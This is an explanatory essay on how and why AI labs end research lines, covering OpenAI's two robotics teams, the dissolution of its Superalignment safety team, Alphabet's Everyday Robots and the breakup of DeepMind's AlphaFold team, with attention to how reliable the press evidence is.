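# Why AI labs abandon research lines and what that means for safety work

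## What a research line is and how one ends

AI labs are companies and institutes, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, that build advanced AI models and do research on them. Each lab runs many research lines at once. A research line is a sustained effort on one question or method, with its own people and computing budget. Labs regularly end research lines, and most endings matter mainly to the people involved. Safety research is a harder case because part of it concerns AI systems that nobody has built yet and may need years of steady work before anyone can tell whether it succeeded.

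In October 2020, OpenAI stopped its robotics research, which had produced a robot hand that could unscramble a Rubik's Cube. The Decoder reported that OpenAI considered robot training data too scarce and thought it could reach artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can) faster without robots. OpenAI began building a robotics team again in January 2025, but it has since disbanded that team and moved its staff to other teams, according to *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (Shao, 2026).

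The other event concerns Superalignment, a safety team that OpenAI set up in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI gave the team four years and pledged it 20% of the computing power the company had already secured (*Introducing Superalignment*, 2023). Ten months later, both of the team's leaders had resigned, and OpenAI told the remaining staff, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them, according to Kahn's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024).

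Robotics research could resume after a gap of about four years, though it lost time. It is less clear that safety research can withstand a similar gap, because its results are supposed to be ready before the AI systems arrive.

### What a research line needs inside a lab

A research line needs people, and often it has few. In Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), a podcast interview, OpenAI's chief research officer Mark Chen said the company had about 500 research staff and about 300 projects. That is fewer than two people per project, and the largest training runs presumably use far more than that. Many of the other projects must depend on one or two researchers, so the lab can lose most of what it knows about a subject when one person resigns.

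A research line also needs compute, the processor time a lab allots to training models and running experiments. Chen said that every one to two months he and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, rank all the projects in a large spreadsheet, and that OpenAI communicates the resulting priorities partly through how it allocates compute. According to Kahn, in the Superalignment team's time managers reassessed the compute budget each quarter, and between reviews researchers could ask for "flex" compute, extra capacity for new projects. Kahn's sources said that managers routinely turned down the team's flex requests.

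Staff outside safety teams made similar complaints two years later. The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), a Financial Times report that draws on ten current and former employees, says that researchers had to apply to top executives for computing credits. Those who did not work on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, often got nothing or too little to test their idea. Chen rejected that account and said that long-term, foundational research still took up most of the company's compute. Both claims could be true, because a lab can spend most of its compute on long-term research into language models and leave too little for everything else. Neither side gave figures that would let an outsider check.

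People who leave a lab also lose access to its unreleased models, even if they keep working on the same question. This loss is easier to overlook. When Chen spoke, just after Google released Gemini 3, he said OpenAI already had models of that standard that it had not yet released. Researchers outside a lab therefore work with weaker models than their colleagues inside. This matters a good deal for some safety experiments. In December 2023 the Superalignment team published tests in which a less capable model supervised a more capable one, as a stand-in for people supervising a machine smarter than they are. Using more capable models brings such tests closer to that situation.

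Finally, somebody has to defend the line when executives set budgets. Kahn's sources thought Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI cofounder who co-led the Superalignment team, was the only person on the team with enough standing to win arguments over compute. But seniority is not always enough. Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research who had led OpenAI's work on reasoning models, wanted to study how a model could keep learning from new data without losing what it had already learned. According to people close to him, the leadership refused his appeals for staff and compute, and the matter ended in a stand-off with Pachocki. Tworek left in January 2026.

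A research line that loses any one of these supports can stop long before anyone announces its end. For example, if a team keeps its name and desks but gets no processors, its research has effectively ended.

### Alignment, interpretability and the long horizon

Alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. A common method in 2023 was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. The method works only as far as the judges can tell a good answer from a bad one. OpenAI argued that people would not be able to do this reliably for systems much smarter than themselves, and it called the search for methods that would still work on such systems superalignment.

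Interpretability is research on what happens inside a neural network when it produces an output. Developers train a network by adjusting a vast quantity of numbers until the outputs are right, rather than writing its rules by hand, and training doesn't explain how the finished network works. Testing a model's behaviour shows only how it acts in the tests, and interpretability researchers hope to find problems that the tests miss. OpenAI's 2023 plan included an automated search for "problematic internals" as one way to check whether a model was aligned.

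Either kind of work can be short-term or long-term. Long-horizon safety research is work that its backers expect to become useful years later, on systems that do not yet exist. The boundary is blurry, since OpenAI also said in 2023 that researchers could study many of these problems on the models available then. But long-term safety work is at a particular disadvantage when managers rank projects. A robotics group can show a hand solving a cube, while the Superalignment team had no such demonstration to aim for. OpenAI stated that solving the problem would include convincing other researchers, with evidence and arguments, that it was solved. A four-year program of this kind would go through 16 quarterly budgets, or 24 to 48 rankings at the pace Chen described, and might have only partial results to show at each.

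There is a respectable case against protecting such work. After the Superalignment team ended, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman wrote that safety work needed a tight feedback loop and rigorous testing. Kahn took this to mean more testing of models under development and less theory about future ones. Researchers can use results to correct their work on existing models, but they may wait years for results that test long-range theory. The argument for protecting the work is that the most dangerous failures may appear only in systems more capable than any available for testing, and by then the research would be late.

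### Closure, dispersal and redirection

A research line can end in three ways. In a closure, the lab disbands the team and stops its work. In a dispersal, the lab disbands the team but moves its members and duties to other teams. In a redirection, the team remains but replaces its method or goal.

Reporters use "disbanded" for both closures and dispersals. VentureBeat used it for OpenAI's 2020 robotics decision, which was a closure because the staff stayed but took up other projects, and nobody at the company carried on with robots. Platformer used it in *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, about a group of seven whose job was to promote the company's stated mission of making AGI benefit everyone. OpenAI transferred all seven to other teams and gave their leader, Joshua Achiam, the title of chief futurist. Shao used "disbands" in a headline about the 2026 robotics team, although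 OpenAI said it was speeding robotics up. The robot researchers joined the main research group under Chen, and the hardware and applied staff went to Brockman's organisation, so on the company's account this was a dispersal.

The coverage of the Superalignment team is the most confusing. Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI* reported that the company had "ended the project", which would make it a closure. Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reported OpenAI's statement that it was integrating the work more deeply into its other research teams, a change that had begun some weeks earlier. Fortune (2024) reported in a single sentence that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold it into broader research.

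A dispersal differs from a closure in what happens to the team's duties, but on the day of the announcement outsiders can see only where the people went. To learn more, they would have to check a year later whether anyone was still working on the old question with a budget for it. Until then, "integrated" is the company's forecast. The same issue is central to a wider dispute. Axios noted that Google and Meta had also spread their safety and responsibility staff across other teams, and that all these companies defended the change by arguing that safety work should happen throughout the firm. Critics answered that a dedicated team is the best way to secure resources and a voice in decisions. Both sides could be right about different firms, and outsiders can't tell which side is right about a particular firm just from hearing that its team was "disbanded".

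A research line can also continue after its team is disbanded. VentureBeat (2021) quoted Ted Xiao, a robotics scientist at Google, who thought closing OpenAI's robotics team need not end its robotics research, because methods it developed on language and code might later carry over to robots. OpenAI's explanation for breaking up its second robotics team supports his view. It told Shao in 2026 that its general-purpose models, including GPT-6 Astra, had turned out to be directly usable for robotics.

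The press rarely reports redirections, because the team still exists. The economist Tom Cunningham left OpenAI's economic research team in 2025 and, according to The Irish Times, suggested that the company was straying from impartial research towards work that promoted it. If he was right, this was a redirection, and few people outside OpenAI would have heard of it if he hadn't resigned.

### Where the evidence comes from

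Company statements are the most reliable source for reporting lines and dates, but they are a weak source for motives and tend to come late. OpenAI closed its robotics team in 2020, but this became public months later, when cofounder Wojciech Zaremba mentioned it on a podcast. In 2026 the company confirmed the end of the second team when Fortune asked. It had registered a stand at a robotics conference in Austin that week, but Shao found it empty.

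Even two insiders on the record can give different reasons. OpenAI's spokesperson said of the 2020 decision that other approaches, such as learning from human feedback, led to faster progress. Zaremba stressed the shortage of data and added that a company devoted to robotics would probably have carried on. These are stated reasons. An inferred reason is one that an observer works out from the circumstances, as when VentureBeat suggested that the cost of robotics and OpenAI's commercial ties to Microsoft might have played a part. A reported reason comes from a journalist's sources, as when people familiar with Tworek's dispute said that Pachocki disagreed with his scientific approach. An inferred reason can be correct, but a plausible motive isn't enough to support it.

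Leaks to reporters can reveal what no company would announce, such as a refused request for compute, but readers cannot see who is talking. Kahn had about six sources, all anonymous, who feared for their jobs or their shares in the company. They agreed that the Superalignment team never got anything close to the promised 20%. One disputed the others' timing, saying the shortage dated from the team's beginning, not from Sutskever's part in the failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. The sources' agreement is decent evidence of the shortage but much weaker evidence of the motive behind it, which most of them could only have guessed at. Reporters have ties too. Platformer's columnist, for example, discloses a boyfriend who works at Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals.

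Departing researchers speak under their own names and from direct experience, but they have often just lost an argument, which may make their accounts harsher. Money can instead discourage them from criticising a lab. OpenAI's exit agreements allowed the company to take back vested shares from former staff who criticised it. Altman said he had not known of the provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was changing its paperwork. The Superalignment team's two leaders left in the same week and gave very different accounts. Jan Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had struggled for compute. Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI that was safe and beneficial.

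Numbers from former staff need the same care. Fortune (2024) reported an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, that nearly half of the staff who once focused on long-term risks had left within several months. Kokotajlo was well placed to know the people, but the fraction depends on who counts as working on long-term risk, and a company could define that group differently.

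Researchers' own technical write-ups are the best evidence on whether a method worked. OpenAI's robotics group reported in 2019 that its best system solved a Rubik's Cube in about 20% to 60% of attempts, depending on the difficulty. Readers could not have predicted from those figures that the company would give up on robotics a year later. Write-ups rarely discuss budgets or internal disagreements, so they are most useful when a team dropped a method for scientific reasons and explained them.

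Job advertisements and press reports help date a research line, but only up to a point. OpenAI's job advertisement *Prototyping Lab Technician, Robotics* describes a team working on general-purpose robots. Briefly's *Inside OpenAI's renewed push into robotics*, a digest of press reporting, says the company's robotics lab opened in February 2025, with about 100 people collecting training data. Shao dates the rebuilt team to 2024, and The Decoder dates it to January 2025. These dates may refer to different events, such as the start of a partnership, the formation of a team and the opening of a building.

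### The endings that leave no trace

All of this evidence exists because somebody had a reason to produce it. Sutskever was famous and the 20% pledge was public, but most research has neither a famous leader nor a public promise. Chen said the hardest calls are the projects OpenAI "just can't fund right now", and since OpenAI ranks about 300 projects every month or two, there must be many such calls. One of the Financial Times' sources said that over the previous year OpenAI had wound down other projects unrelated to language models. The article does not name them. Refusing a project does not always end a research line, but some lines must end because a project ranked low and its researcher moved on to something else.

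The known cases are therefore a skewed sample. They probably include too many quarrels and too few endings where everyone agreed that an idea had failed. They may also make safety teams look unusually short-lived, because a company that breaks up a safety team makes news and a company that drops an obscure training method does not. Studying these cases closely can show how a decision was made and what happened to the people afterwards, but not how often research lines end. To tell whether safety lines end more often than others, one would need several years of Chen's spreadsheet and the equivalent from every other lab.

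## Robotics: OpenAI's closure and return, and Alphabet's Everyday Robots

OpenAI says it ended its first robotics team because it expected to reach AGI sooner without robots, and started a second because its general-purpose models had become good enough to control them. Between those two decisions, Alphabet, Google's parent company, shut its Everyday Robots unit. Labs never resume most of the research lines they drop, so nobody finds out what was lost by stopping, but OpenAI's return to robotics makes a rough estimate possible.

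### A hand trained in simulation

OpenAI's 2016 research plan included a robot that could do basic housework, according to *OpenAI撤销机器人团队* (宋, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. A robot that learns by trial and error needs a huge number of trials, but real robots are slow and break, so the team trained the control software in simulation and then transferred it to a real five-fingered hand from the Shadow Robot Company. By 2018 the hand could turn a block to a chosen orientation. A year later, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) described how it manipulated the cube.

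An ordinary solver program computed the moves to solve the cube, and the learned software controlled the hand to carry them out. Each move required the hand to turn the top face by 90 degrees or flip the cube to bring another face to the top, without dropping it. Cameras tracked the cube's position, a motion-capture system tracked the fingertips, and in most experiments sensors inside the cube measured the angles of its faces.

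No simulator matches reality exactly, and software trained in only one simulated world tends to fail outside it. After training on simulated images with no variation, one of the team's vision networks misjudged the cube's orientation by about 4 degrees in simulation and about 129 degrees on real images. With varied training images, the errors were about 6.5 degrees in simulation and 7.8 degrees on real images.

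The team's remedy was to vary the simulation at random, so that the real world would look like one more variation. In its earlier work, people had chosen the amount of variation by hand. For the cube, the team wrote an algorithm, automatic domain randomization, that chose it during training. Each physical parameter $i$, such as friction, gravity or the size of the cube, has a range from $\phi_i^L$ to $\phi_i^H$, and each simulated trial draws a value evenly from that range. The ranges start with zero width, at values that the team measured on the real robot. The algorithm then repeatedly sets one parameter to an edge of its range and counts how many moves the software completes. If the average over several trials beats an upper threshold, the algorithm pushes that edge outwards, and if the average falls below a lower threshold, it pulls the edge back in. The team measured the overall spread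 across all $d$ parameters as

$$\mathcal{H} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\log(\phi_i^H-\phi_i^L).$$

Training therefore gets harder only as fast as the software improves. By the end, simulated gravity ranged from 6 to 14 metres per second squared (the real figure is about 9.8), and the heaviest simulated cube weighed more than four times as much as the lightest.

Akkaya and colleagues hypothesised that a network with memory could not memorise a separate strategy for each of so many different worlds, and would have to learn to work out how its current world behaved. Their simulated trials support this. The first flip of the cube took longest, and later flips settled at about four seconds, roughly 1.6 seconds faster. When the researchers erased the network's memory partway through a trial, the network slowed down again and then recovered.

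This took several months on 64 graphics processors and 920 machines with 32 processor cores each. The software accumulated about 13,000 years of simulated experience. The researchers then gave each version ten attempts on the real hand. A half scramble required 15 face turns to solve and a full scramble 26, the most any cube can need.

| Training | How the system sensed the cube's faces | Half scramble | Full scramble |
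|---|---|---|---|
| Variation set by hand, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic variation, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic variation, months | Sensors in the cube | 30% | 10% |
| Automatic variation, months, widest ranges | Sensors in the cube | 60% | 20% |
| The same software as in the row above | Cameras | 20% | 0% |

The 20% rate means two successes in ten attempts, but almost no cube needs 26 turns, so the hand would have done better on typical ones. The trend matters more for the later decision. Longer training on wider variation kept producing better results, so the method had not visibly stopped improving when OpenAI gave up on it.

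### Zaremba's reasons for stopping

Wojciech Zaremba led OpenAI's robotics research and ended it, a decision he called hard. He gave his reasons in Weights & Biases' podcast interview *What could make AI conscious?*, which made the closure public. *OpenAI abandons robotics research* (Oitzman, 2021) brought the news to the robotics trade on July 20, 2021, about nine months after the decision.

The team that complained of a shortage of data had 13,000 years of experience to train on, but that experience covered only one hand and one cube. Robotics had no equivalent of the vast store of existing text from which a language model could learn about the world in general before anyone taught it a particular task. This stage is called pre-training, and in GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, it consisted of predicting the next word. Zaremba said his team had expected to go very far with reinforcement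 learning (trial and error with rewards) on data that the robots generated themselves. He had since come to believe that pre-training gave a model "100X cheaper IQ points". He said that, from the standpoint of building AGI, the robotics program was missing components.

He also said he might change his mind if somebody found a natural way to collect a great deal of robot data, or if video models became as powerful as text models. But he said video needed orders of magnitude more compute than text, and the resulting models would probably be too large to run easily in real time. Robotics had several such problems at once, and he preferred fields with one or two. He still believed in the team's approach and did not regret the work, which he said had produced insights for other projects.

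Zaremba had an interest in defending the decision, but his stated reasons are specific enough to check. OpenAI's bet on pre-training succeeded within about two years, when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. That success alone does not show that robotics had to stop, and Zaremba's account leaves open whether a small robotics group could have survived alongside the language work. Google is a partial comparison, because its researchers kept working on robots and began to run them with language models.

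### Everyday Robots

In April 2022 Google researchers released SayCan, a system in which a language model broke a request into steps for a robot. To clean up a spill, for example, the robot should fetch a rag and go to the spill. Other software had to turn "pick up a rag" into movements, and Williams (2026) explains in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* that this was the bigger bottleneck. Google's RT-2 made progress on this problem the next year. Researchers took a language model that could also process images and trained it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations, until it could directly output the position and rotation of a robot's gripper. Pre-training had supplied the general knowledge that Zaremba thought robots lacked, and a fairly modest amount of robot data taught the model to control the gripper. RT-2 also confirmed his worry about size, since the largest version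 ran on four AI chips outside the robot and could issue only one to three commands a second.

Everyday Robots built the robots used in those demonstrations. The unit grew out of X, Alphabet's laboratory for long-shot projects, and its one-armed, wheeled robots wiped tables and sorted rubbish in Google's offices. Wired reported in February 2023 that the unit had more than 200 staff and that Alphabet was shutting it down, weeks after the company announced about 12,000 job cuts. A spokesperson said that some of the technology and part of the team would move into existing robotics work at Google Research. Hans Peter Brondmo, who had run the unit, wrote in Wired in 2024 that Google had cited overall costs as the reason for the closure, and that the robots and a small number of the people ended up at Google DeepMind.

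So the stated reason was money, and nobody at Alphabet claimed the research had failed. The project ended for most of the staff because Alphabet gave up trying to turn the robots into a product, but some of the research continued at Google. RT-2 came out about five months after the shutdown, and Google DeepMind was still releasing robot models in 2026, including Gemini Robotics 2. The work could continue because a separate group of Google researchers already used the same robots and data. OpenAI had no such group in 2020, so the work stopped when Zaremba disbanded his team.

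### Hiring again

OpenAI returned to robotics through other companies. It invested in the robot maker 1X in 2023, and in 2024 it began developing AI models for humanoid robots made by the startup Figure. Figure ended the partnership in February 2025 and said it would build its own robot AI.

By then OpenAI was rebuilding its own robotics team. It hired Caitlin Kalinowski from Meta in late 2024 to lead robotics and consumer hardware, and began advertising robotics jobs in January 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI takes another shot at building robots* suggested that OpenAI might have concluded that software alone would not lead to AGI, found a way around the data shortage with better simulations, or seen a business opportunity. These motives are inferred, and the later hiring fits all of them. The Decoder took the hiring of Chengshu Li, a Stanford researcher who had worked on tests for humanoid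 household robots, as a sign that OpenAI wanted to build humanoids.

OpenAI's first large investment went into data. By January 2026, five years after Zaremba had named the shortage of data, OpenAI's year-old data laboratory in San Francisco had more than quadrupled in size, its collectors worked in three shifts, and the company was planning a second site. These details come from a Business Insider investigation, summarised by the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) in *刚开出330万元年薪抢人，OpenAI突然撤销机器人团队，行业要变天了！* (2026).

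Kalinowski resigned in March 2026 over OpenAI's agreement with the US Defense Department, so her departure is poor evidence about the state of the robotics work. At the end of May, Sam Altman posted a call for people in hardware, systems, operations and machine learning (Ticong, 2026, *Sam Altman Revives OpenAI’s Robotics Ambitions in Hiring Push*). He planned to start with robots for infrastructure and eventually give everyone a personal robot. The Decoder, in *OpenAI starts with infrastructure robots*, judged that goal to be many years off and suspected that OpenAI wanted training data in the nearer term.

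On September 19, 2026, a search for "robotics" on OpenAI's careers site returned 27 job listings, up from 11 in May, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI 重新造机器人* (2026). OpenAI wanted people to design gears and motors, build test rigs, write low-level control software, run data collection and manage suppliers, as well as a commercial lawyer for robotics alone. The old team had bought its robot hand and modified it, but the new one meant to design its own moving parts, apparently so that it could improve the machine and the model together.

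### Sora and the "side quests"

While expanding in robotics, OpenAI was cutting back elsewhere. Shao reports that Altman told staff in 2025 to abandon "side quests", and that the company then dropped several projects so it could use their computing resources for its core products. The best known was Sora, its video generator, whose app OpenAI gave up in March 2026.

OpenAI closed the app but kept the researchers behind it and moved them to world simulation for robots. A world simulator is a model that predicts how a physical scene will develop, including what will happen if a robot's arm moves in a certain way. A model that makes realistic video already has to capture some of this, because a cup in a convincing video must fall when somebody lets go of it. The new goal matched one of the two conditions Zaremba had set in 2021, powerful video models, and the data laboratory addressed the other.

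These choices suggest that Altman still counted robotics as part of the main effort, and that "side quest" did not cover everything outside language models. Robotics was expensive and years from a product, yet it gained staff in the same months that OpenAI dropped the Sora app. The company's published statements do not explain how it decided what was a side quest.

### The second team breaks up

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, on September 3, 2026. The following week Thijs Simonian, who worked on robotics at the company, connected Astra to a cheap robot arm and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture. Williams reports that the painting was strikingly good by the fifth attempt. Other people soon used Astra to pick up blocks, slice cucumbers and solve a Rubik's Cube in simulation. Earlier language models had mostly given robots high-level instructions,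 but Astra could specify the exact positions a gripper should move to.

O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains*, reports on an October Nvidia study that used a simulated test of handling objects. An agent running Astra succeeded 74.8% of the time, against 51.0% for the best specialised robotics models on the same leaderboard. 宋 adds that the 74.8% figure depended on a set-up with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and that Astra scored 66.3%, still above the specialised models, when it generated the robot's actions directly.

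In mid-November OpenAI confirmed the dispersal. It told Shao that at the start of the year its researchers had expected to make progress by building on models such as Sora, but that the success of general models had changed their minds. Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, read the move as a sign that OpenAI considered robotics "no longer a special problem". OpenAI had made a similar move in July, when it merged its safety and research organisations (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*).

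The timing supports the company's explanation. In September it was still recruiting gear designers, and in mid-October Altman was telling people that a robot's "brain" was harder to create than its body, according to Parvez (2026), in *OpenAI is building a humanoid robot*. The plan changed within weeks of the Astra results, as one would expect if the results caused the change. OpenAI was also under pressure over costs. Shao notes that it reportedly lost $10.9 billion in its latest quarter and was preparing for a possible stock market listing. But moving researchers to another team doesn't reduce the payroll, so any saving would have had to come from shared compute, cancelled plans or unfilled jobs. David Schnurr, an OpenAI engineer, responded to the news by saying that robotics research was continuing and that 15 jobs were open, as 钟 (2026) reported in *OpenAI组织调整，解散机器人团队*. That is well below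 the 27 open in September, though the two counts may cover different kinds of jobs.

The team had existed for about 22 months, counting from its first job advertisements. Some coverage made the episode look more abrupt than it was. 宋, for example, counts from Altman's announcement in May and describes the team as 166 days old.

Whether general models can replace a robotics team is still in dispute. Astra had to stop for seconds at a time to plan its next movement, and it is far too large to run on board a robot, the problem Zaremba had foreseen for video models. 虎嗅网 reports that GPT-6 succeeded only 10% of the time on a puzzle task that required precise contact and control of force, the kind of skill the hand team had worked on. Russ Tedrake, a roboticist at MIT, pointed out that companies with robots on factory floors gather data about those sites that general datasets cannot reproduce.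 Some researchers expect one large model to eventually handle both reasoning and movement, and outsiders have begun to measure how close that is. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) introduced a test in which a language model controls a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. The model practises each task five times, keeps only its own notes and code, and is then tested on ten new scenes.

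### What the gap cost

OpenAI kept some of its robotics knowledge during its years without a robotics team. The hand team had published its method in detail, and several of its members stayed at OpenAI and used what they had learned on other projects there. Jerry Tworek, who later led the work on reasoning models, co-wrote the Rubik's Cube paper.

Working robot skills do not last as well, as a result in the same paper incidentally shows. Akkaya and colleagues took the software that had turned blocks in the earlier project and ran it, unchanged, on their 2019 equipment. Its average fell from 18.8 successful turns in a row to 4.0, which they presumed was due to changes to the hand and the simulation. Each average comes from ten trials, so the numbers are rough, but the drop is large, and it happened while the team was intact. Software saved in 2020 would have been of very little use on a humanoid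 in 2025.

Some of the lost knowledge is about maintaining hardware. To keep the hand running, the team had moved cables inside the fingers and widened a pulley in the wrist, which made one tendon last more than three times as long. People who have done such repairs can usually do the next ones faster, even on a different machine, so a company that hires a new team has to pay for that experience again.

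Only part of the cost of rebuilding came from the closure. In 2020, OpenAI had no humanoid, no network of parts suppliers and no laboratory with 100 data collectors. Most of the 27 jobs advertised in 2026 were for things the old team never had, and OpenAI would have needed to pay for them even if it had kept that team.

The pause seems to have set back OpenAI's robotics models little, if at all. Astra overtook systems from groups that specialise in robotics, including Physical Intelligence, a startup that builds models for robots. If language work was the faster route to that result, moving people and compute out of robotics in 2020 may even have helped. Zaremba's decision looks right on the grounds he gave, but he was also lucky. He had expected robot data or video to supply what was missing, and it came largely from general-purpose models.

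OpenAI probably lost ground in hardware and in data from real robots, where its progress in other areas could not compensate. During the pause it relied on partners for robot bodies, and when Figure left it had to start on its own. Altman has set 2027 for the first public demonstration of OpenAI's humanoid, and until then outsiders have little evidence of how far the company has caught up.

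## AlphaFold: a team broken up after reaching its goal

The researchers who built AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, had reached their goal when the lab moved them to other work. OpenAI, by contrast, gave up its first robotics program while the goal was still far away. The AlphaFold team's breakup became public in summer 2026, and neither of the two outside scientists Scientific American asked about it was surprised. They could judge the decision because DeepMind had picked a goal that outsiders could check.

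### A contest with hidden answers

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional structure, which largely determines what the protein does. Measuring one structure can take years and needs equipment worth millions of dollars. When DeepMind announced its main result in *AlphaFold* (2020), biologists had catalogued about 180 million protein sequences but only about 170,000 structures. DeepMind's goal was to predict the structure from the sequence. By one estimate, a typical protein could fold into 10³⁰⁰ different structures, too many for a computer to try them all. Most accounts date the project to 2018, but in November 2020 DeepMind described four years of work, so some of it must have begun earlier.

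DeepMind first entered CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, in 2018. John Moult of the University of Maryland and Krzysztof Fidelis founded the contest in 1994. Every two years, laboratories tell the organisers about protein structures they have just measured or are about to measure. The organisers release only the sequences, and competitors typically have three weeks to submit predictions, as *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* explains. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the measured structures. CASP (2026) bars assessors from competing in the parts they judge.

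The main score, GDT_TS, measures how much of the predicted chain lies close to its true position. *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* defines it as the average of four percentages:

$$\text{GDT\_TS} = \frac{P_1+P_2+P_4+P_8}{4}$$

Here $P_d$ is the percentage of amino acids, each located by its central carbon atom, that lie within $d$ ångströms of where the experiment found them. An ångström is a tenth of a nanometre, a bit less than the width of an atom. A prediction that places 70% of the amino acids within 1 ångström, 90% within 2, 98% within 4 and all of them within 8 scores 89.5. Moult regards about 90 as competitive with experiment.

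In 2020 the second version, AlphaFold2, had a median score of 92.4 across all targets and 87.0 in the hardest category. The next-best predictions for the hardest targets scored below 60, which means they got the overall shape right but many details wrong. The assessors knew DeepMind only as group 427. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* recounts that one of them, Nick Grishin, said the group was either close to solving the problem or had somehow cheated. Cheating was unlikely because one target, a membrane protein from a microbe, had no known structure to copy. Another assessor, Andrei Lupas, had been stuck on it for close to a decade, and AlphaFold2's prediction enabled his group to solve it. At the end of the conference Moult declared the problem solved for single protein chains.

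Other laboratories could reproduce AlphaFold2. DeepMind trained it on public data, using the equivalent of 100 to 200 graphics processors for a few weeks, and published the method in 2021. For each protein, AlphaFold2 looks up related sequences from other organisms, because two positions that tend to mutate together are often close to each other in the folded shape. It combines this with an estimate of the relative position of each pair of amino acids, refines both repeatedly, and outputs a structure with a confidence rating for each part. DeepMind later put more than 200 million predicted structures online for free. In 2024 John Jumper, who co-created AlphaFold2, and Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, shared half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

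### The breakup

The Financial Times reported the breakup in late July 2026. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic*, DeepMind had reassigned most of the AlphaFold papers' original authors over the previous year. Some now worked on projects built around Gemini, Google's large language model, and others on enzyme design, nuclear fusion or genomics. Another group had gone to Isomorphic Labs, the drug discovery company that Alphabet spun out of DeepMind in 2021. Nearly a quarter of the papers' full-time DeepMind authors had left the company altogether.

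Jumper and a colleague, Jonas Adler, had moved earlier in 2026 to "Code Strike", a Google team trying to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI in AI coding. In June, after nearly nine years at DeepMind, Jumper announced he was moving to Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic*). Adler and a third AlphaFold researcher, Alexander Pritzel, went there too. Fortune (2026) mentioned these exits alongside employees' complaints that work was shifting from London to California, but did not report that the three left for that reason.

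DeepMind confirmed the reassignments, but a spokesperson said that many had happened more than a year earlier, according to Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed*. If so, the team was already breaking up by mid-2025, a year before the public learned of it. The company also told Engadget that many of the researchers were still working across Google, DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs (*Google DeepMind disbands its Nobel-prize winning AlphaFold team*).

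After the AlphaFold team broke up, its work mostly continued, but in separate organizations. AlphaFold's database and prediction server remain online, and DeepMind updates the database with EMBL-EBI, a public bioinformatics institute, as EMBL announced. Isomorphic Labs continues the research on better predictions. Bloomberg's *Alphabet’s Isomorphic Labs Nets $2.1 Billion For AI Drug Design* (2026) reports that the company raised that amount in May 2026. But Isomorphic keeps its newest model private, so outside scientists can't build on it as they built on AlphaFold2.

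DeepMind said it broke up the team because its strategy had changed. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads its science work, said that for nine years the lab had given every project a concrete goal, and that "the strategy has evolved". The lab now also builds Gemini-based systems to help scientists with many kinds of problem and eventually automate parts of their work. iFeng's *专注Gemini 谷歌解散AI系统AlphaFold团队* (2026) also reports DeepMind's comment that the moves reflected its evolving scientific priorities. Scientific American mentions reported friction inside Google over Hassabis's decision to give AlphaFold away, because it brought prestige but little direct revenue. There is no report that this friction led to the breakup.

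Outside scientists said the job was done. Moult thought DeepMind had chosen protein folding because success or failure would be clear, even to DeepMind. "They did it," he said. "What's the next mission?" Debora Marks, a computational biologist at Harvard Medical School whose group's earlier methods helped lay the groundwork for AlphaFold, said she would have done the same.

Their reading explains why the breakup did little harm better than it explains the timing. The team met its goal in 2020, but DeepMind kept the work going long enough to release AlphaFold3 in 2024, which also predicts how proteins interact with DNA, RNA and possible drugs. The difference by 2026 was the competition over language models and coding agents. It is plausible that DeepMind wanted these researchers for Gemini and found it easier to move them because they had already met their original goal. Moving Jumper and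 Adler to a coding team fits this explanation, though DeepMind has not confirmed it.

### What remained unsolved

Moult's statement that the problem was solved applied to single protein chains. Many proteins work as parts of larger assemblies or switch between several shapes, and researchers still struggle to predict those shapes and how other molecules will bind to the proteins. DeepMind had listed some of these problems in 2020. A lab could stop at this point if its goal was to predict single structures, but understanding how proteins work would have taken many more years of research.

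CASP's organisers responded to AlphaFold by making the contest harder. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports that in the 2024 round, predictors missed none of the folds, or basic shapes, of single domains, the compact units that make up proteins. But progress in other areas seemed to have levelled off. For 2026, CASP asked laboratories for structures that AlphaFold3 struggles with, such as antibodies attached to their targets and proteins with few known relatives, which are difficult because AlphaFold gets much of its information from related sequences.

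Other groups have taken up these problems. At the 2026 conference in Rome, a team from Nankai University and China's National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin took first place in several categories, including immune complexes, as 毛 and 杨 (2026) reported in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*. The team's system runs several prediction programs side by side and picks the best candidate structure. The result shows that the contest and the research continued without the AlphaFold team, but not that the problem is solved, since every entrant may have scored poorly.

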